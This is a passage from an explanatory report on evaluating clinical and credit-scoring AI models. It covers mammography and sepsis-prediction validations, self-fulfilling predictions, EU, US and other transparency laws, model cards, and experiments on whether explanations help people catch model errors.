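The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher than with standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its target and did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

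The trial also did not settle whether women benefit from the extra detection. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screening would probably have found some of the other tumours. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

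A screening programme cut its reading workload by almost half without a detectable loss of safety, and nobody had to understand how the software reached its scores. The result does not justify letting the software work alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also doesn't show whether explanations would have helped, since neither group tested them. The findings may well hold in other countries. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in routine screening, where cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and radiologists recalled slightly fewer women with AI. That study is weaker evidence because it was not randomized.

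MASAI tested radiologists and software together, which matters because an accurate model does not always make its users accurate. Sánchez reviews a randomized trial that used written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Independent tests can also expose a product that works badly. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, released a model that estimated each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, so it was opaque mainly because Epic kept its details secret, rather than because it was complex.

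*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic, the model's developer, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, despite raising an alert in 6,971 stays. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so it identified one patient whom doctors might have been slow to treat for every 38 stays with an alert.

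The two sets of figures differed mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted. A model can do well on that test by flagging patients whom doctors have already begun to treat. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh thought the company's definition was not clinically meaningful, though he did not accuse it of a faulty analysis.

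Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside validations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools in general had lower AUCs in real hospitals than in the company's own reports.

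Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis and can adjust to each hospital's records. It is probably harder to interpret than the first version, but it predicts better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The second version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

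False alarms remain a problem. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. The study was not designed to test whether the model saves lives.

Tests protect patients only if hospitals act on the results. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

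### Changed conditions and rare failures

A drug is the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's performance depends on local patients and records. In the 2026 study, the threshold score for detecting 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

Software can also change faster than researchers can test it. MASAI's interval-cancer results appeared three years after the last woman joined the trial. Epic's second version was available to hospitals for more than three years before its first large multicentre validation. A company can release several updates in that time.

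The people who use a model may change as well. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. Something else may have caused the drop, because the study only compared two periods. But a trial that measures only how well doctors perform with AI cannot show whether they have become worse without it.

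Rare failures can go undetected even in a very large trial. Suppose the mammography software had a fault that made radiologists miss every cancer in 1% of women, perhaps those with an unusual implant. MASAI's AI group would have included about 530 of these women, and about four of them would have had cancer. Missing all four would reduce the measured detection rate by less than one percentage point, which is within the trial's margin of error of about four points in either direction.

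Random failures are also difficult to rule out. If none of the 53,000 women in the AI group had a certain kind of accident, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or more than 50 per million women screened.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A model can harm patients and become more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict who will live for another six months, and treats only patients with good prospects. The model correctly learns that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the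 hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones, and the hospital used to give them all radiotherapy. Sixty of the first group and 40 of the second lived for six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the second group would have. The model predicts survival rates of 60% and 40%, and the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

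| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| All survivors | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's AUC rises because the difference between the two groups has grown. A manager who monitored only the AUC would conclude the model was doing better than expected.

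Comparing predicted and actual survival rates would reveal a problem, since the model predicted 40% for the second group and only 20% survived. But the usual response is to retrain the model on recent records. The new version would predict 20%, the hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy, and the predictions would match the results. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted rates are right both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has not changed anyone's outcome and is useless for decisions.

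A beneficial model can look like a failure for the same reason. Suppose a model sorts patients into two groups of 100, and without treatment 30 in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group would have a heart attack. Doctors use the model to give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its heart attacks to 10. The model has helped prevent 20 heart attacks, but its AUC has fallen from 0.66 to 0.50 because the two groups now have the same risk. The hospital might then withdraw the model for being no better than chance.

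The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or nobody. In simulations of that case, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could keep or improve their AUC even when treatment effects were not extreme.

A related problem could have affected the 2026 study of Epic's model, which counted patients as sepsis cases only if, among other things, doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. An alert that prompted a doctor to order both could have helped make the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the new alerts had little such effect. But all four health systems had already used alerts from the old version, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of having alerts rather than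 none.

### Trials, monitoring and staged release

Supporters of testing reply that hospitals should measure what happens to patients, not only how well a model predicts. If the cancer hospital had randomly assigned patients to the old policy or the model's policy and counted survivors, it could have discovered the harm regardless of the AUC. If the survival rates were 50% and 40%, a trial with about 385 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

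Such trials become impractical when the outcome is rare. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the MASAI researchers as saying their study "was not powered to show superiority". A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have the same 80% chance of confirming a fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000.

Monitoring after release can fill some of the gap if hospitals track patients' outcomes and know how doctors treated similar patients before. In the radiotherapy example, a rising AUC was a bad sign because the hospital had previously treated everyone. The same rise would have been a good sign if the hospital had previously treated nobody and doctors had used the model to give a helpful treatment to the patients with the best prospects. Hospitals also need a comparison group, since more deaths may only mean that sicker patients have arrived.

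A staged release limits how many people a fault can reach. A hospital can first run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to doctors, and then introduce it in a few wards. If several hospitals adopt it in random order, those still waiting can serve as the comparison group. Sánchez reports a stroke care trial that used this design. MASAI also had an early safety check after about 80,000 women had joined. Radiologists with AI support were finding 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, above the researchers' minimum acceptable rate of three.

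Silent testing is easiest before anyone depends on the model. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently, side by side, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients.

Even a careful trial exposes its participants to any fault nobody found beforehand. If the Pittsburgh team had not learned of the asthma pattern from a readable model, a trial of its neural networks might have revealed the mistake only after some patients had died.

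## The case for legal duties of transparency and explanation

A credit model can pass every test and still be wrong about one applicant, perhaps because a credit agency has confused her debts with her sister's. Good average results will not help her discover the mistake. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in "The Right to Explanation" (2022) that people need explanations to defend their own interests against institutions that make decisions about them. On this view, the bank owes the applicant its reasons, and the law should require it to give them even if it is unwilling.

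Organizations that use models, and the officials who regulate them, also have a claim to information. A manufacturer knows more about its product than the hospital that buys it does, and has little reason to disclose problems. Epic kept the details of its first sepsis model secret while hundreds of hospitals relied on it.

### Who needs which information

The applicant needs to know which facts about her counted and whether a different fact would have changed the result. A nurse using a model needs to know its limits, for example that nobody tested it on patients taking steroids. If a patient dies, a court has to decide who was responsible, so it needs a record of what the manufacturer told the hospital and what the staff did with the model's output. An inspector looking for faults needs the target variable, the data and the test results.

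A single document will rarely serve all these readers. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German catalogue for assessing AI applications, deals separately with transparency for users and affected people, transparency for experts, and auditability. The legal duties also come from several laws. The European Union has two main statutes, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s.

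| Duty | Who receives the information | When | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The person whose data a company uses | When the company collects the data, or within a month if it got them elsewhere | Contesting a decision |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The same person | On request | Contesting a decision |
| US adverse-action notice | A refused credit applicant | Usually within 30 days of a complete application | Contesting a decision or improving the next application |
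| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by certain high-risk systems | On request, after the decision | Contesting a decision |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The organization that uses a high-risk system, and its staff | With the product | Using the system properly |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Regulators | Before the product goes on sale | Finding faults and assigning responsibility |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Regulators, companies that build on a general-purpose model, and the public | From the model's release | Using the model properly and finding faults |

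An individual right to an explanation is a poor way to find faults that affect many people. Researchers found the racial bias in the care-management software only by comparing thousands of patients, and no single patient's explanation would have revealed it. To use the right, a person also has to know that there was a decision. A borrower who is refused a loan gets a letter, but a discharged patient whom the hospital's model rated as low risk doesn't get a phone call, and so may never learn that a decision was made.

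### The GDPR and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exemption must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

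Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require companies to tell people when they make fully automated decisions about them, and Article 15 lets people ask about this later. All three articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation only in recital 71, a non-binding part of its preamble, and in 2016 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no such right existed. The EU's Court of Justice has since settled much of the dispute in two cases about credit scores.

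The 2023 case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores but does not lend money. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an article by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, only the lender's refusal would count as a decision, so the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could say it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

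In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

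An expert appointed by a Vienna court listed what the company should tell her:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether its account was accurate.

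The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the claimant had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and held that the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

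That suggestion closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and her co-authors proposed in 2017. It creates a problem for companies that planned to send customers a list of SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that people cannot, in general, use such values to work out how the prediction would change if an input changed, so a concise and readable list might still not answer the question the Court had in mind.

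The words "actually applied" legally require the explanation to be faithful, but they do not give the customer a way to check that it is. She can verify that the company has her correct address, and she can demand an explanation of why the score she received differed from the one behind the refusal, but the Court did not give her the formula or other people's scores. If a company objects that information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to hand the information to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Without help from a court or authority, she has to take much of the explanation on trust.

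Enforcement was also slow. The customer had won a final decision in Austria in October 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled. After the ruling, the Austrian court still had to decide the dispute, according to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract that far, though everyone in the EU with a credit score can now rely on the ruling.

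### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The AI Act regulates products. The provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organization that uses it. The Act's strictest disclosure duties cover high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one.

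Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before selling a high-risk system. The documentation must describe the system's general logic, main design choices, training data and tests, and state what the system is designed to optimize for. The provider must give it to regulators on request, but not to the public.

Deployers get less detail but more practical help. The AI Act's *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, and known circumstances in which it may be dangerous. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it automatically, and override it. Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, requires deployers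 to choose people competent to do this.

These duties help to assign responsibility as well as to prevent mistakes. If the instructions warn that nobody has tested a model on patients taking steroids, a hospital that uses it on those patients cannot easily blame the provider. If the provider knew about the lack of testing and left out the warning, the hospital has a good defence.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble says that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

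The rules will cover a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could start selling a credit model in November 2027 and keep selling it under the old rules if it never made a significant change. This gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes to old models, and Epic's original sepsis model shows how long hospitals may keep using an outdated product.

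Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone whose application a bank employee rejected after reading a score.

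The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and it is unclear how anyone can use the right before then. Read literally, the exemption for older systems also frees the organizations that use them from Article 86. The right does not cover critical infrastructure or medical devices that are high-risk only under Annex I. A patient whom the hospital's model rated as low risk might therefore have no right to an explanation under the Act, depending on how regulators classified the model.

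Other parts of the act already apply. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the models, and publish a summary of the training content. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Article 50, which took effect in August 2026, requires simpler disclosures. According to the European Commission, providers must design systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

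Supervision is behind schedule. Member states had to appoint supervisory authorities by August 2025, but when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote about the adopted Omnibus nearly a year later, only five had formally notified the Commission of a contact point. Three more were waiting for final national decisions.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, before the EU's high-risk rules. Companies must tell users in advance when a service uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, a category that includes many systems in health care, hiring and lending. For high-impact systems, they must also be ready to explain the result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data, as far as this is technically possible. Because of that last condition, a company may be able to argue that its network is too complex to explain, an excuse the EU's Court of Justice refused to accept.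 The Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law asks lenders for something much shorter. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. A notice might read like this:

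> Dear Ms Alvarez,
>
> We cannot approve your application for a $12,000 car loan. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - Income insufficient for amount of credit requested
> - Balances on revolving accounts too high compared with credit limits
>
> We used a report from Northside Credit Bureau, which did not make this decision and cannot explain it. Your credit score was 641, on a scale from 300 to 850. You may ask the bureau for a free copy of your report within 60 days, and you may dispute anything in it that is wrong.

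The real notice would also include a statement about discrimination and the name of the agency that supervises the lender. If Ms Alvarez has paid off her credit cards, she can tell from the notice that the bureau's records are out of date, and she knows where to complain. But the notice does not specify how much more she would have to earn, and the lender does not have to explain why a factor counted against her.

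The official commentary on Regulation B leaves the method of choosing reasons open. It accepts two ways of doing so for a point score, and they can give different answers. Suppose that a lender requires 80 points and Ms Alvarez has 60:

| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Her shortfall | Average for all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 30 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
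| Debt | 20 | 26 | 6 | 35 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 22 | 26 | 4 | 29 | 7 |

A lender that compares the rejected applicant with people who just passed will report income and debt as the two main reasons. One that compares her with all applicants will report debt and credit history. Both notices would be truthful, but she would learn only from the first that her income was a problem. A neural network doesn't give each factor separate points, so the lender has to estimate them with a method such as SHAP, and explanation methods disagree with one another.

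The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it said that a lender could not use a model so complex that the lender was unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023, it added that a lender could not tick the nearest reason on the sample form if the true reason was something else, such as where the applicant shopped. Guidance is less durable than regulation, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in one day in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons is in Regulation B itself, so it does not depend on guidance.

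Bank supervisors have instead tried to find faults in opaque models before customers suffer from them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk that shaped practice across the industry. They told banks to keep an inventory of their models, document each one well enough for an outsider to understand how it worked, and have qualified people who had not built the model challenge it. These reviewers were to examine the theory behind a model as well as its results, and to consider whether staff might use a sound model for the wrong purpose. Customers never see these files, but an inspector with the whole file is much more likely to find a systematic fault than a customer whose letter gives two reasons for a decision.

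### Public bodies, source code and registers

Governments have less reason than companies to keep their formulas secret, since they do not compete for customers. A 2016 French law lets people ask how an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision about them. The authority must disclose the data and their source, the operations the algorithm performed, and the parameters it applied to the person's case, with their weights where appropriate. The law also covers decisions in which an official merely consulted the algorithm, so it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR.

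Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025, when it ordered the government to give Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, access to the source code of BOSCO. This program checks whether households qualify for a discount on electricity, and Civio had found that it was refusing eligible people. Civio asked for the code in 2018, but the government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed with the government. The Supreme Court reasoned that citizens should be able to check how the state makes automated decisions.

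Reading the source code is a good way to check a program like BOSCO, which applies rules that officials wrote. A programmer can compare each line with the law and find any that wrongly exclude people. The code for a neural network mostly describes how to multiply large tables of numbers, and those numbers determine the behaviour that matters. To check such a system, Civio would also need the trained model, and it would learn more by testing the model on invented households than by reading the code or the numbers.

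An *algorithm register* is a public list of the systems a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and the Netherlands later set up a national one. An entry usually gives a system's purpose, the data it uses, its role in decisions, the human oversight, the known risks and a contact. Registers help people who do not yet know that an algorithm affects them, as well as journalists and researchers looking for systems to investigate.

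An empty register can also mislead, because readers may assume that an unlisted system does not exist. The British government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to publish records of their algorithms, but The Guardian reported in November that none had done so since. More records followed in December. The EU is building a public database of high-risk systems. Providers must also register systems that have an Annex III use but that they judge not to be high-risk. The EU shortened these entries in the Omnibus, so providers no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons for that judgement. They must still document the judgement and show it to regulators on request, but outsiders will find it harder to notice a doubtful judgement.

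### Model cards

A *model card* is a short document that developers publish with a model. Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues, then mostly at Google, proposed the format in 2019. A full card describes:

- who made the model, which version it is and how they trained it;
- what it is for, and which uses its developers advise against;
- the groups and conditions for which its performance might differ;
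- the performance measures, the test data and the results, including separate results for each group;
- ethical concerns, warnings and recommendations.

A model card is for people who are choosing a model or trying to use one properly. It is similar to the leaflet that comes with a medicine, and does not explain individual decisions.

Most developers don't document their models' risks. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected every model card on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in July 2024. Of 765,973 models, 461,181 had a card, and 64,116 of the cards had a section that mentioned risks, limitations, bias or something similar. But 54,448 of those sections contained no real information about risk, nearly always because the developer had left the website's template blank.

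That leaves 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, with any substantive account of risk. After removing duplicates, Rao and colleagues had only 2,672 cards with distinct risk sections, about 0.6% of all cards. In an earlier collection from October 2022, the share was 1%, so the total number of cards grew much faster than the number with distinct risk sections.

These figures make documentation look worse than it is for widely used models. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and many uploads are experiments or slight variations on somebody else's work. Models whose cards had their own risk sections averaged about 118,500 downloads, although the researchers raised this average by keeping only the most popular card from each set of duplicates. Even in completed risk sections, developers wrote mostly about technical limitations, safety and bias, and little about fraud and manipulation, which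 are common in records of actual harm.

Hugging Face's model cards are mostly voluntary, so the study supports the argument that developers will not disclose enough unless required to. But a legal duty does not guarantee disclosure. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit and notify candidates. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The law largely leaves employers to judge whether their tools are covered, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or has no covered tool. A better law would require employers that rely on an exemption to say so publicly.

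### Secrets, gaming, unread notices and cost

Companies object that disclosure would give away their trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access to their own data where this would reveal a trade secret. A court or authority must balance the interests in each case. This balancing protects a company's formula from its competitors without making secrecy a complete defence, but it depends on judges and officials who can understand what the company hands over.

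Even short explanations can reveal a formula if enough people compare them. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose income minus half their debt is at least £29,000. It tells an applicant with £10,000 of debt that she would have qualified with an income of £34,000, and another with £30,000 of debt that he would have qualified with £44,000. If they know that the rule is a simple weighted sum of income and debt, they can work out that each extra pound of debt requires 50p more income, and from that the whole rule. Working out a model with more inputs would take more applicants, and a neural network would take far more, so the companies with the most sophisticated models have less to fear from this than they might claim.

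People may try to game a rule once they know it. Rudin replies that a good measure rewards real improvement, but this is little help to a tax authority looking for fraud. The law can still let inspectors see the details without making the rule public.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made a more fundamental objection in "Slave to the Algorithm?" (2017), arguing that people harmed by a decision usually want somebody to put it right, and that an explanation may only give them a new burden. Most people never read privacy notices, and there is little reason to expect them to read notices about algorithms. Edwards and Veale also doubted that a narrow right in the GDPR would cover many of the cases that worried the public.

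The Court of Justice has since broadened the right and ruled out the least useful disclosures by requiring short, plain explanations. But the objection still applies to people who lack the time, money or confidence to complain. The best reply is that a disclosure can protect people who never read it. A single organization asked for BOSCO's code, and every household that the program wrongly refused could benefit if the government corrected it. One competent inspector with a manufacturer's technical documentation can act for everyone the product affects. This is a reason to give regulators and independent researchers much more information than individuals get, as Edwards and Veale also suggested in recommending audits.

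Inspectors need suitable data as well as documents. They cannot measure racial bias without knowing people's race, and the GDPR normally makes that information difficult to use. The Omnibus lets providers and deployers of any AI system use data on race where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. It adds no duty to check for bias beyond those already in other rules.

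Objections about cost have changed the law more than any others. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties and let companies with up to about 750 employees and €150 million in annual turnover use the simplified documentation already available to small firms. Small developers have a legitimate complaint, because a technical file costs roughly the same to prepare whether a product has ten customers or ten thousand. But a small firm's model can harm as many people as a large firm's, for example if the firm supplies a scoring tool to every hospital in a country.

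A careful developer can also supply much of the information that a transparency duty requires with little extra work. A company that has chosen a target variable, tested the model on different groups and decided which uses are unsafe only has to write down what it already knows. The duty is burdensome mainly for companies that have not done this work, and without it, any faults they missed would harm the people whom the model scores.

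## Whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

A model's faults would do less harm if the doctors and nurses who use it could catch its mistakes case by case. Supporters of post-hoc explanation expect people who see a model's reasons to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The AI Act's human-oversight duties are based on a similar assumption. Critics say that reasons may only make a model more persuasive. Researchers have tested both views in experiments with thousands of people.

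People can misuse a model by following it when it is wrong (*over-reliance*) or rejecting it when it is right (*under-reliance*). In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues also compare each decision with what the person thought before seeing the recommendation, which separates people the AI misled from people who would have been wrong anyway. They call it a *negative consultation* when someone gives up a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation, and a *positive consultation* when someone gives up a wrong judgement for a correct recommendation.

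### How an average can hide over-reliance

Suppose nurses review 100 of a model's recommendations, of which 80 are right. Adding explanations makes the nurses agree with the model more often:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the model is right (80 cases) | 72 | 76 |
| Correct decisions when the model is wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 6 |
| All correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

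With explanations, the nurses' average accuracy stays at 82%, but they miss 14 of the model's errors instead of 10. The average also depends on how accurate the model is. If the nurses behaved the same way with a model that was right 95% of the time, explanations would seem to raise their accuracy from 88% to about 92%. With a model that was right 60% of the time, their accuracy would fall from 74% to 69%.

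This problem affects much of the early evidence in favour of explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier studies had mostly used models far more accurate than their users. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with a model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would therefore have improved their scores.

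### Reviews and law school questions

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, others saw the model's answer and confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words in the reviews, or gave a short written argument for the logic questions. About 100 people completed each version, and they earned more for correct answers.

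On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the model was right 84% of the time. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

The averages combined opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who may then have learned to distrust it.

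### Readable models and unusual apartments

Some over-reliance might come from unfaithful explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that added up an amount for each feature. Some participants could read the formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment.

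People who could read the two-feature formula were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped. Everyone then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could read the formula corrected this price less than people who could not, although they could see the bathroom figure that caused the error.

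The later experiments suggest that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those with the readable formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, participants with the readable formula did almost as well as those with the opaque version.

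These results do not refute Rudin's case for readable models, because someone inspecting a formula may still find a fault that a busy user overlooks. The Pittsburgh pneumonia team discovered the asthma rule by reading a model and discussing it with doctors, rather than by using it on one patient after another.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions came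 from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

With a standard model and explanations, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided baseline. With biased predictions it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss, even though they showed the model's fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

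A clinician who notices such a highlight learns that the model's reason is bad, but not what is wrong with the patient. She has to rely on her own judgement, so the explanation can at best return her to her unaided accuracy, which would still have prevented most of the harm. The study used written cases and images. A clinician with a real patient could order another test, but would have less time to interpret a heat map.

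Clinicians may also not look at explanations when they most need them. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, one clinician said they would probably open an explanation only if the prediction conflicted with their own impression. A clinician who does this will catch few of the mistakes they share with the model. For example, if a nurse and the model both took a steroid patient's normal temperature as reassuring, the nurse would have no reason to open the explanation.

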